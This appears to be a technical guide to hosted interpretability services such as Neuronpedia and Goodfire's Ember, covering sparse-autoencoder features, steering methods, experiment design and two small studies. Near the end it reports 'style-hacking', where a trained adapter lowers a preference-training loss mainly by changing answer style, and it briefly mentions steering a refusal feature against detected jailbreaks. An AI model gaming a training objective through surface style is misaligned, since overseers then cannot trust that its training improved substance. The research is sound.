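# Using hosted interpretability APIs and feature browsers for research with little compute

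## What hosted interpretability tools offer, and which ones still run

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For language models, the work normally needs open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download, and a graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory to run them. Researchers who use a hosted interpretability service don't need the GPU, because the operator runs the model and the software that breaks its internal numbers into labelled parts. They can read or change those parts through a website or an API, an interface that other programs can call. Most services include a feature browser, a site for searching the labelled parts and reading the texts that activate each one.

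The two best-known hosted interpretability tools are Neuronpedia, a free and open-source platform that still runs, and Ember, an API that Goodfire launched in December 2024 and deprecated a little over a year later. Both use the same few ideas.

### Activations, features and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. Most tools look at the residual stream, a vector at each token that every layer of a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) reads from and adds to. At a middle layer, this vector therefore holds the accumulated results of all earlier layers.

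Reading that vector one number at a time reveals little. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each one a direction that overlaps a little with the others. PAIR, a Google research group, gives the example of a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. The concepts of Shakespeare, literature and nature might all play a part in the answer, but any one entry in the activations may respond to many different concepts.

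A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, undoes some of this packing. Researchers train this small network to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction in activation space that ideally matches one human concept. The full set of features an SAE learns for one place in one model is called its dictionary. A dictionary for one layer is no use at another, so SAE names are detailed. GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, the example in Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*, includes the model, the layer, the residual stream and the initials of the researcher Joseph Bloom.

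Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, sets out the arithmetic. Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder computes

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of h measures how active one feature is on this token, and most entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

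x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. The rebuilt vector never matches exactly, and the difference, ε = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second sums the entries of h, which pushes them towards zero, and β sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Goodfire also tracked L0, the average number of nonzero features per token, and a measure it called fidelity. Fidelity is how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x, divided by how much worse it predicts text when zeros replace the SAE's output.

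Steering changes a model's output by way of the same equations. The operator changes one entry of h, decodes, and adds the old error ε back in. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels and the whole procedure comes down to

x' = x + strength × feature direction

where the strength is the change in that feature's entry of h. The model's remaining layers carry on from x'.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose x = (3, 1) and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). This is a small case of superposition, with three concepts in a two-number vector. The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with a bias of −0.5 for each feature, and the decoder has no bias. The encoder's sums are 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5, so after ReLU h = (2.5, 0.5, 0). The reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5) and the error is (0.5, 0.5).

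Steering towards the inactive feature with strength 2 gives (3, 1) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.6). Switching off the (1, 0) feature instead means a strength of −2.5, which gives (0.5, 1). The remaining 0.5 along that direction is part of the error term, which steering doesn't change.

The rule moves activations in a straight line, which causes problems. Users of Goodfire's tools kept finding a "sweet spot" between too little strength, which did nothing, and too much, which produced gibberish. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, explains why in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Models tend to arrange related concepts on curves, with the days of the week on something like a circle. A straight push from Monday to Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day, so the later layers receive a vector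 unlike any in training.

Training gives a feature an index and a direction but no name. A language model usually writes the label, which is a short description. Goodfire collected texts that activated each feature, weakly as well as strongly, and asked Anthropic's model Claude what they had in common. To score a label, Goodfire gave it to a language model and asked the model to distinguish a text that activates the feature from one that does not. In a harder test, the model had to pick the one text out of four that activated the feature, and the wrong answers came from the ten features with the most similar labels. Goodfire reported that the labels could distinguish even similar features. The labels were weakest for features that fire on punctuation and special tokens, because Claude tended to describe the token itself and miss the information about context stored there. Many of the most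 influential features fire on these tokens.

### The work that an operator takes over

Researchers who work without hosted tools first need a GPU with enough memory to hold the model. At two bytes per parameter, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes. The larger Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card holds.

Then the researcher has to collect activations. Goodfire ran text through the model, extracted a vector for every token, shuffled the vectors so that neighbouring tokens would not appear together in training, and wrote them to disk. Each vector from Llama 3 8B's residual stream contains 4,096 numbers, so storing the vectors for a hundred million tokens takes about 820 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

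Training the SAE takes experience. Goodfire found that an SAE trained on ordinary web text transferred poorly to chat. Mixing chat and web text produced more varied features, but also many more that never or almost never fired, and the features that did fire seemed less suitable for steering. Goodfire settled on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. A newcomer would have to learn such things by trial and error, with a training run for each attempt. The last step is labelling, which takes at least one language-model call for every live feature in the dictionary.

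A hosted service takes over all four jobs, though the researcher still has to choose the question, prompts and controls, and judge the results. The tradeoff is that the operator decides which models, layers and dictionaries are available, and for how long.

### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT2-Small, an early OpenAI language model. It soon became a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, as Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. Players wrote explanations of what a neuron responds to and language models scored them, in the hope that the results would help train models to explain neurons accurately. The site gathered over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's.

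Lin still thought the game was too narrow because it served only a small part of one research question. In early 2024, with Bloom setting the direction, Lin closed the game, turned the site towards SAE research and opened an API. On 31 March 2025, Lin released the platform's code and more than four terabytes of data covering 11 models and over 60 million features and other concept vectors. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and SAEs, and a study built on Neuronpedia's public data does not depend entirely on one website staying up.

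The basic unit of the site is the feature dashboard. As Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes it, a dashboard shows the texts on which the feature is most active and the output tokens that it makes more or less likely, and it has a box for testing the feature on new text. Each feature has its own web address, so a paper can link to the exact one it used. Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, part of the current documentation, lists a good deal more, all of it usable "with no setup and no GPU":

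- steering, with features from the site or with a researcher's own vectors;
- 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models, with explanations from community researchers (MLP neurons are the individual hidden units inside a transformer's layers, the parts that SAEs were supposed to improve on);
- circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the intermediate steps between a prompt and the next token;
- the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic researchers that displays the concepts active in a model at each token, whether or not they appear in the output;
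- natural language autoencoders, also from Anthropic, which translate activations into plain English without a fixed dictionary of features;
- an API and data exports, for using all of this from code or downloading it.

The site therefore no longer covers only SAEs, which is useful because researchers still disagree about the right unit of study. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely, contrary to the long-held view that they mix too many unrelated concepts to be worth studying directly. All five work at Goodfire, which published a browsable atlas of neurons with the paper in November 2026.

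Neuronpedia has also expanded its range of models, which now runs from GPT2-Small to recent open models such as Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Users can search 50 million features and vectors. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic.

### Ember

Goodfire, founded in 2024 as a public benefit corporation, began with a demonstration website that opened on 25 September 2024. Users could chat with Llama 3 8B, which ran with an SAE on layer 19, and see beside the chat which features had contributed most to a chosen output token. The software calculated each feature's contribution from gradients, which measure how much the token's score would change with a small change in the feature, and summed over all positions in the text. Users could then turn those features up or down and watch the answer change.

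During the preview, Goodfire found patterns in steering that the equation alone does not predict. Some features worked reliably, while others that looked almost the same had little or no effect. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, but suppressing a behaviour often took several, perhaps because the dictionary held near-duplicates of the same feature, or because later layers restored what the intervention had removed.

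Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published that November, made the commercial case for steering. A prompt either asks for concise answers or does not, whereas a feature for conciseness can be adjusted by degrees, and Goodfire plotted average response length against the setting. It also acknowledged that steering only draws on what a model already contains, so adding new knowledge still requires fine-tuning.

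Ember launched on 23 December 2024 with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Users could search for features by concept, read their activations on any text, and set their strengths during generation, either by hand or with an automatic mode that picked features based on a short request. They could also make steering conditional. In one demonstration, Goodfire strengthened the model's refusal feature only when the software detected the pattern of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training).

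Ember could also turn features into classifiers. The user runs labelled texts through the model, records how active each feature is on each text, and trains an ordinary classifier on the results, which is simple enough to do in an afternoon. For financial sentiment, Goodfire used a decision tree with three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and reached 75% accuracy. The launch post does not give the accuracy of trivial guessing on the same data, so the figure is hard to judge. The attraction is that a person can read the entire classifier and quickly see, for example, that a feature about ownership stakes is an odd basis for judging sentiment.

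Neuronpedia's home page claims "the world's first interpretability API (March 2024)". That date is nine months before Goodfire launched Ember, which it called "the first hosted mechanistic interpretability API". Lin says Neuronpedia's early-2024 API also supported steering. Goodfire's claim is easier to defend if it is narrowed to the first such API for a chat model as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

On 10 January 2025 Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember as open weights. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports that the SAE for the 8B model reads layer 19 and has an average of 91 features active per token, while the one for the 70B model reads layer 50 and has an average of 121. In February 2026 Goodfire added a note to its older posts saying that it had deprecated the SAE demo and the API. New studies therefore can't rely on Ember, and anyone repeating an old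 study that used it has to rewrite the code for another tool. Both SAEs can still be downloaded from Goodfire's Hugging Face page, and Neuronpedia hosts the one for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Silico

Silico, Goodfire's later product for outside researchers, is an AI agent that does the research, whereas Ember gave users direct access to features. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, a company profile with sources checked in August 2026, the user states a research goal, and the agent plans experiments, runs them across a group of machines and returns results that the user can inspect. SAEs are one of several methods it uses. Verdantix, a research firm, lists Silico as a macOS download for individuals, with a separate version that companies can run on their own infrastructure.

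Silico cost $1,000 a month at launch. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that this buys enough credits for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which works out at very roughly $25 to $45 each. Users can also spend the credits on GPU time, and those with their own machines pay nothing for compute. The subscription is much cheaper than Goodfire's consulting projects, which can run to seven figures, but it is a lot for a student who would once have tried Ember over a weekend. Goodfire offered half price for the first two months and said it would make grants to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. These terms date from the launch, and Balsam hoped to bring the price down, so anyone budgeting for Silico would need a current quote.

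## Planning and running a small study on a hosted service

A student who can't afford Silico can still run a small steering study on Neuronpedia for free. Pirate speech is a good practice subject because anyone can recognise it and Goodfire has already tried it on a large model. The student might test whether one feature can make a chat model talk like a pirate without making its answers less accurate. They would measure both pirate speech and accuracy, and compare steering with the obvious alternative of asking the model to talk like a pirate.

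### Choosing a model and layer

Neuronpedia doesn't run every model it lists. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides feature dashboards for Gemma 4 31B, but the site hasn't enabled inference (running the model on new text) for them. Users can search and read those features but can't test them or steer with them unless they ask the Neuronpedia team for access. The site's Available Resources page, which lists the models and layers that have inference, is worth reading before choosing a research question.

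The available layers also limit what a study can test. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Neuronpedia offers one set of SAEs at layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27. A researcher could use it to compare early layers with late ones, but not to follow a concept from each layer to the next. Steering experiments usually start with the middle layers. When Ramp Labs tried steering vectors in a Qwen model, steering at early layers corrupted grammar, and steering at late layers disrupted fluency without much changing what the model was reasoning about. Only a small band of middle layers worked, and that band may well be elsewhere in other models.

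A student can study steering toward pirate speech with at least two sets of hosted models. Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE in November 2025 and enabled steering on it later that month, so a student can nearly repeat Goodfire's own test. Another option is Google's smaller Gemma 3 family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced a suite of SAEs for those models, illustrates steering with a "pirate" set of features that turns a bland answer about personal preferences into one about plundering.

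### Finding a feature and testing its label

The quickest way to find features is to search their labels for "pirate". This misses any feature with a poor label, so the student should also run some pirate speech through the model and see which features activate. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a version of this second search that ranks the features token by token. In Lin's demonstration on a text about the Magna Carta, the top feature was active on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references.

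Two filters make the results readable. One hides the beginning-of-text token, where activations can be high enough to obscure all the others. The other hides features with high density, meaning those active on a large share of all tokens. A strict density filter can also hide features that are legitimately broad, and Lin had to loosen it to find one for words starting with "z". Each search covers one source, which is one SAE at one layer. To find a feature for pirate speech, it helps to run the same paragraph in pirate speech and in plain English, and keep the features that respond only to the pirate version.

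Next comes the dashboard, where the label deserves some suspicion. Feature 3126 of the layer-20 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has three labels on Neuronpedia, each from a different language model:

- "specific spell features and their effects in a gaming context"
- "Code snippets or game-related text snippets"
- "specific spells or abilities"

Researchers studying magic spells or code would find this feature by searching labels. The output tokens it promotes most include "omento", "BOA" and "stringstream", which have no obvious connection to spells, so steering with it may not make the model write about spells.

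The top examples on a dashboard are a small and unusual sample. Feature 3126 has a density of 0.155%, and its dashboard draws on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. At that density, the feature would be active on roughly 7,300 of those tokens. The few that activate it most strongly may all concern spells, while the thousands that activate it more weakly concern something broader, so the weak examples need reading too.

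The student should then test the label on new sentences. *Announcing Neuronpedia* calls this a crucial part of checking whether a researcher has understood a feature, because the strongest examples can mislead. For the pirate feature, the student might write 20 sentences of pirate speech on varied subjects and 20 similar sentences that are not pirate speech, such as a news report about piracy off Somalia, a complaint about pirated software, a sailor's weather log, or a line of Scots dialect. The student should write all 40 sentences and decide how high an activation counts as active before running any of them.

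If the feature is active on 18 of the first 20 and 6 of the second 20, its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its precision is 18/24, or 75%. If those six are all news reports about piracy, the feature responds to pirates as a subject as well as to the way they talk, and steering with it may produce an answer about pirates in ordinary English.

Testing a feature requires both sentences that should activate it and sentences that should not. Lin tested the "z" feature through Neuronpedia's API on 427 Scrabble words starting with "z", and it was active on every one. This is strong evidence against absorption, a common SAE fault in which a general feature fails to activate on some words because more specific features activate instead. But because the list contained only "z" words, the test could not show whether the feature was also active on other words.

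### What goes into a steering request

Steering works through the website or through code. Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the guide to this function, gives a complete example request:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | "The most iconic structure on Earth is" | text for the model to continue |
| modelId | gemma-2-2b | the model |
| layer | 20-gemmascope-res-16k | the source: layer 20, Gemma Scope SAE, residual stream, about 16,000 features |
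| index | 3124 | the feature's number in that dictionary |
| strength | 38.5 | how much of the feature's direction to add (a negative number removes it) |
| strength_multiplier | 4 | a factor applied to the strength of every feature in the request |
| steer_method | SIMPLE_ADDITIVE | the steering rule |
| temperature | 0.5 | randomness (0 always picks the likeliest token) |
| n_tokens | 48 | maximum length of the output |
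| presence_penalty | 0 | penalty on tokens already written (0 is off) |
| seed | 16 | starting point for the random choices, so that a repeat gives the same output |

The amount of steering is the strength times the multiplier, so this request adds 38.5 × 4 = 154 times the feature's direction. A paper that reported only "strength 38.5" would understate the steering by a factor of four. It is best to leave the multiplier at 1 in one's own work. The presence penalty should stay at zero, because repetition is one of the clearest signs of too much steering and the penalty would hide it.

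The server returns the model's default output and its steered output. Gemma 2 2B is a base model, which continues text and has no training as an assistant, so this example uses the completion address, /api/steer. A pirate study needs a chat model and /api/steer-chat, which takes a list of messages. In a sample for Neuronpedia's Python library, the user asks for a one-sentence story while steering with a "dinosaurs" vector. The call returns a sentence about the last dinosaur roaring, the raw text with its formatting tokens, and a link to the saved chat. The chat page has a setting for whether to steer those formatting tokens. Either choice is defensible, but it has to be the same in every condition.

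Neuronpedia offers three steering methods, and each uses the strength setting differently. Let v be the unit vector in the feature's direction and let s be the strength. Let p = x · v, which is how far the activation vector x already extends along v.

- Simple Additive, the default, is the steering rule from the previous section: x' = x + s v.
- Orthogonal Decomp keeps the part of x that does not lie along v and multiplies the rest by the strength: x' = (x − p v) + s p v.
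- Projection Cap treats the strength as a ceiling. If p is above s, the method lowers it to s, and otherwise it leaves x alone.

The two-dimensional example from the previous section, with x = (3, 1), shows how far apart they can be at strength 2:

| Method | Along (1, 0), where p = 3 | Along (−0.6, 0.8), where p = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Additive | (5, 1) | (1.8, 2.6) |
| Orthogonal Decomp | (6, 1) | (3.6, 0.2) |
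| Projection Cap | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

In the right-hand column, the vector already points slightly away from the feature, and Orthogonal Decomp doubles that component, moving the vector further away. The method therefore suits a study that amplifies something already present or erases it (at strength 0), but it is a poor way to introduce something new. Simple Additive is the natural choice for that, for example to make a model talk like a pirate. Projection Cap does nothing in that column because the vector's component along the feature is already below the cap. Its main use on the site is the Assistant Axis, a tool for keeping a chat model in its assistant persona.

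### Choosing a strength

Under Simple Additive, the strength is in the same units as the feature's activations, so a first sweep might try a quarter, a half, one, two and four times the highest activation on the dashboard. Each feature needs its own sweep. Ramp Labs found that a strength that gently nudged a model towards "expense management" could make it incoherent when the concept was 17th-century Dutch painting.

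In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a pirate feature through Ember. Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was both coherent and in pirate speech.

At strength 0.4, a few pirate phrases appeared. At about 0.5, the style shifted completely and Claude's score rose sharply. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, but the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model had started giving astronomical quantities in knots and at everyday scales. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but the score was still high.

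Goodfire had asked Claude to judge style and coherence, so an answer in fluent pirate speech could score well even if it got the size of a galaxy wrong. A student running this study should therefore get separate scores for pirate speech, coherence and factual accuracy, and give the judge a list of correct facts to check against. McGrath and colleagues expected a factuality score to fix this problem, but warned that there might be others they had not found. Scoring about 50 answers by hand, without knowing which condition each came from, is a quick way to catch them.

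Those three scores make the choice of strength easier to defend. If accuracy matters, the right strength is the lowest one that reliably changes the style, which in Goodfire's test was between 0.5 and 0.6. Those values don't apply to other setups, because they come from one feature and one question, and Ember's scale evidently differs from Neuronpedia's, where the documented example adds 154. The student should also choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another, since the best of five strengths on a given set will look a little better than it is.

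### Controls and the request budget

The first control is the same model with no steering. It needs no separate requests because Neuronpedia returns the default output with every steering request.

The second is a plain prompt, such as "Talk like a pirate", followed by the question. Without it, a study can show that steering works but not that it is worth using instead of a prompt. Researchers still dispute how the two compare. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a Stanford page of comic song lyrics about the dispute, describes a paper subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" and a later reply arguing that SAEs can outperform those baselines. The prompted answers need the same three scores as the steered ones, because a model told to talk like a pirate may get facts wrong too.

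The third is a handful of random features at matched strength. Any large push can make a model less accurate or change its tone, so if random features reduce factual accuracy as much as the pirate feature does, the drop has little to do with pirates. The student should use random numbers to pick the features from the same dictionary, discard any that are never active, and keep the rest however they behave. The pushes should be the same size, which is the strength times the length of the feature's direction. If the directions all have length one, equal strengths are enough.

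Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds. One candidate and five random features, on 20 prompts at five strengths, make

6 × 20 × 5 = 600 requests,

which takes 2.5 hours. The plain-prompt control adds 20 requests and five minutes. Three seeds for each combination, to see how much the answers vary by chance, would bring the steering runs to 1,800 requests and 7.5 hours, so that version should run overnight. Anyone planning a study should look up the current limit first. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports that the new software behind the site makes higher limits possible, though the steering guide still gives 240.

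Five random features are a fairly weak control, because a pirate feature no better than a random one would still come first of six about one time in six. A better design is to test the pirate feature alone at all five strengths on 20 prompts (100 requests) and choose one strength. The pirate feature and 19 random features are then run at that strength on 20 fresh prompts (400 requests). This takes just over two hours and reduces the chance of coming first by luck to one in 20. It slightly favours the pirate feature, because some of the random features might have had a larger effect at another strength.

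### Saving the work

The student should save every response in full, with the date and every field of the request, because a hosted service can shut down, as Ember did. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) offers no warranty of any kind. The site stores steering results and searches so that users can reload them, but it doesn't store one-off tests of a feature on new text. The student therefore needs to record the sentences used to test the label and the activation on each.

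Feature pages also change. In November 2025 Neuronpedia replaced many of its labels for Gemma Scope features, including labels in the dictionary that the example request uses. A paper that cites a label should therefore quote its wording and give the date. Inserting "/api/feature/" after the site's domain in a feature's address returns the whole page as structured data, which takes a few seconds to save.

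The most useful line on the page may be the location of the SAE, which for the example dictionary is google/gemma-scope-2b-pt-res/layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71. Google published several SAEs for the same layer, and this line identifies the exact file, so another researcher could repeat the experiment even if Neuronpedia closed. The new output might not match the original word for word, because a seed fixes the random choices only while the software stays the same, and Neuronpedia has since moved to a new engine.

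### When to move to one's own compute

Some questions don't fit a hosted service. Neuronpedia's steering calls return text, so a researcher who needs gradients to find which features contributed most to an answer has to run the model themselves. The same is true for studying a layer that has no SAE on the site, or a model that the researcher has fine-tuned. Large experiments may also require this, because 10,000 steering requests would take almost 42 hours at the current limit. Researchers who only want to read a lot of features can use the bulk downloads linked in Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, and the team can usually prepare a missing one within 48 hours.

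Remote access to a model's internals is an intermediate option. The researcher writes code that reads or changes activations at chosen points, and a shared cluster runs it. *eDIF* (2025) reports on a European pilot of such a service for researchers who can't host large models themselves, which most open-source interpretability libraries require users to do.

Working independently of a hosted service requires the model's weights, the SAE's weights and a library to connect them. Google's and Goodfire's SAEs are free to download. SAELens, from the organisation behind Neuronpedia, loads and trains SAEs, nnsight gives access to activations, and circuit-tracer builds the circuit graphs that Neuronpedia displays. Speed matters for large sweeps, and according to *vLLM Lens*, tools built on the standard Hugging Face Transformers library run on the order of ten times slower than vLLM, a program for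 serving models quickly. Neuronpedia's open-source interp-engine is built on vLLM.

Which GPU to rent depends on how much memory the model needs. Gemma 2 2B needs about 5 gigabytes and its layer-20 SAE another 0.3, so an ordinary gaming card will do. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 24-gigabyte card is the sensible minimum, and Llama 3.3 70B needs two 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs. Some of the memory left after loading the weights goes to the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. For the 70B model, the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, so twenty simultaneous 500-token conversations need a little over 3 gigabytes. These figures are for running a model. NAIRR's *GPU Estimate*, a guide for applicants to the US national AI research programme, notes that the memory needs of running a model and training one differ by an order of magnitude. interp-engine's GPU Sizer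 suggests the smallest suitable GPU for a particular model.

The rental cost is the number of GPUs times the hours times the provider's hourly rate. Rates change often, so a budget needs a current quote. A small study needs few hours. At 48 tokens each, the 600 answers total 28,800 tokens, and a small model producing 40 tokens a second would generate them in 12 minutes. Downloading the weights and fixing the code will take most of the rental time.

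Researchers who still want the dashboards can host Neuronpedia themselves. The project's setup instructions, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, recommend at least 16 gigabytes of RAM and include a version for machines without an Nvidia GPU. The database starts empty, so users have to import features. They then have to start a separate server for the model, one model at a time. The instructions include an example of swapping in a fine-tuned model's weights. Users who have trained their own SAE can generate dashboards for it in half an hour to a few hours, depending on the hardware and model size.

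## What newcomers did with Ember: the 2024 hackathon and two small studies

Newcomers could use Ember a month before the API's public launch, at the Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon, which Apart Research and Goodfire ran from 22 to 25 November 2024. Each team carried out a small research project and wrote it up. Apart Research uses such hackathons to find people who could work in AI safety, and it lists "putting Goodfire's interpretability tools to the test" among its services to partners.

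One local site was in Groningen, the Netherlands, where the AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) provided a room and food. The group's announcement, *Hackathon*, lists three themes: exploring features and measuring what happens when they change, building tools to find and test features, and making dashboards to monitor interventions. Prizes went up to $2,000. The experts included Neel Nanda, who created the interpretability library TransformerLens, and Tom McGrath, first author on Goodfire's pirate study.

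### Steering a model through tic-tac-toe

A member of the Groningen group entered a project called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). The entrant used rewards and penalties to train a small neural network, the Steerer, to choose steering strengths that would make Llama 3.1 8B better at tic-tac-toe. Llama's weights stayed fixed.

Each of Llama's turns went as follows:

1. The Steerer received the state of the board.
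2. It produced 20 numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, one steering strength for each of 20 features.
3. Ember applied those strengths while Llama wrote its move, a number from 1 to 9.
4. The program read the move and gave the Steerer a reward: +10 for the best move, −2 for a weaker one, −5 for an invalid one and −10 for text that contained no readable move.

The entrant trained the Steerer for about 200,000 steps, running 12 games in parallel because API calls were slow. The training used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that suits continuous outputs like the Steerer's. Even a game this simple needed that many steps because the Steerer had no access to Llama's gradients and had to learn from rewards alone.

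For the test, Llama played 500 games with the Steerer and 500 without. It always moved second, against an opponent that never makes a mistake, so a draw was the best possible result. Llama drew 64 games (12.8%) without steering and 96 (19.2%) with it, an improvement of 6.4 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms.

The entrant checked the difference with Fisher's exact test. The two versions drew 160 games in total, and the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 64 to 96 if steering made no difference. The entrant reported p < 0.05, and the counts give a value a little under 0.01, so luck in the games probably doesn't explain the difference. The size of the gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 11 percentage points. The test also covers only one trained Steerer, and another training run might have produced a better or worse one.

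The choice of features matters more for interpreting the result. The entrant picked 20 features strongly associated with the numbers 1 to 9, because the full dictionary was too large to explore in a weekend. The Steerer received the board as input and could adjust features for each possible answer. It could have learned tic-tac-toe itself and pushed Llama towards the right digit without improving Llama's understanding of the game. In one position where every square except 7 lost, the Steerer strongly amplified a feature for the number seven, which fits this explanation. The other features it changed most in that position had no direct connection to the board, so the entrant could explain only part of the Steerer's behaviour, even with labels on every feature.

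When Llama made three invalid attempts in a row, the program played a random move for it. This happened 17.7% of the time without steering and 19.6% with it, a difference that was not significant. Draw rates from only the games without these random moves would give a cleaner comparison.

The study had an unsteered control but none of the other controls recommended in the previous section. A Steerer trained on 20 random features would show whether using number-related features mattered. One fixed set of strengths for every board would show whether the Steerer had to respond to the position, and a prompt with some advice on strategy would show whether prompting could work as well as steering. The most revealing comparison might be with a network of the same size that plays the game directly. If that network drew nearly every game, Llama would only have been hindering the Steerer's play.

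Repeating the training on Neuronpedia would be impractical. At one request per step and 240 requests an hour, the 200,000 steps would take 833 hours, or about 35 days. Running games in parallel wouldn't help, because the limit is on requests per hour. The 1,000 test games, with up to four moves each, could add another 17 hours.

### The follow-up paper

By September 2025 the project had grown into a paper, and the work had moved off Ember. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, downloaded the Gemma Scope SAEs for them, and ran everything on a single Nvidia GH200, a data-centre GPU. The new controller, called an adapter, reads the residual-stream vector x at every token and can change any feature in the dictionary. It first computes a raw value for each feature,

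a = A x + b

and then shrinks each value towards zero by a learned threshold τ:

vᵢ = sign(aᵢ) × max(|aᵢ| − τᵢ, 0)

With thresholds of 0.5, raw values of 0.9, −0.2 and −1.1 become 0.4, 0 and −0.6. The adapter would amplify the first feature, leave the second unchanged and suppress the third. The SAE's decoder turns v into a change in the residual stream, as in ordinary steering.

Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter by gradient descent, which requires running the model oneself. The task was preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that judges rate more highly. Each example has a prompt q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The training method, SimPO, minimises

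L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|q) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|q) − γ )

where π is the probability the model gives to an answer, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable per token than the rejected one. β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win.

The researchers wanted to find out what preference training teaches. Every change the adapter makes goes through a labelled feature, so they could check which kinds of feature it relied on. They had a language model sort the features by label into "style" (formatting, lists, punctuation) and "alignment" (ethics, safety, honesty). Then they switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the loss again.

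| Model | Changes switched off | Features in the group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0 | 2.58 |
| | alignment | 11,143 | 2.63 |
| | style | 15,391 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 0 | 2.46 |
| | alignment | 2,920 | 2.67 |
| | style | 1,889 | 3.21 |

Per feature, style mattered nearly 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", because the adapter lowers the loss by changing how answers look. One of the features it amplified most in the smaller model is labeled "Dashes and em-dashes in text".

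The comparison depends on the sorting, which agreed only moderately with human judgement, scoring from 0.448 to 0.764 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The alignment group also looks very broad, since it included about a fifth of the features active in the unsteered models. The researchers report that style still came out ahead under pessimistic assumptions about sorting errors.

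A bigger problem is that the models' benchmark scores fell sharply. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the smaller model's score fell from 53.45% to 7.05% and the larger one's from 75.73% to zero. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to open-ended requests, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the SAE's features mix style with mathematical reasoning, and that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no penalty for drifting far from the original model.

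This makes it harder to draw conclusions about ordinary preference training, which changes all of a model's weights. In the smaller model, full SimPO training damaged maths too, leaving a score of 4.40%. But a 9B model with full SimPO training scored 77.78%, slightly better than the original, so the training must have affected the larger model somewhat differently from the way the adapter did. The adapter may have relied on style partly because it could act at only one layer and only through the SAE's features.

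The researchers also trained new adapters that could not change style features. The larger model's maths score recovered to 18.57% and its AlpacaEval win rate to 5.57%, while the smaller model's maths score dropped further, to 1.97%. TruthfulQA scores rose by about four points in the smaller model and less than one in the larger. Changing style features therefore caused some of the damage, but even without those changes, both models performed far worse than they had with no adapter.

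In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, another team (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) has since trained a controller to choose SAE features at each token. They log its choices so that researchers can see which features change the output when amplified.

### Medical answers and job applications

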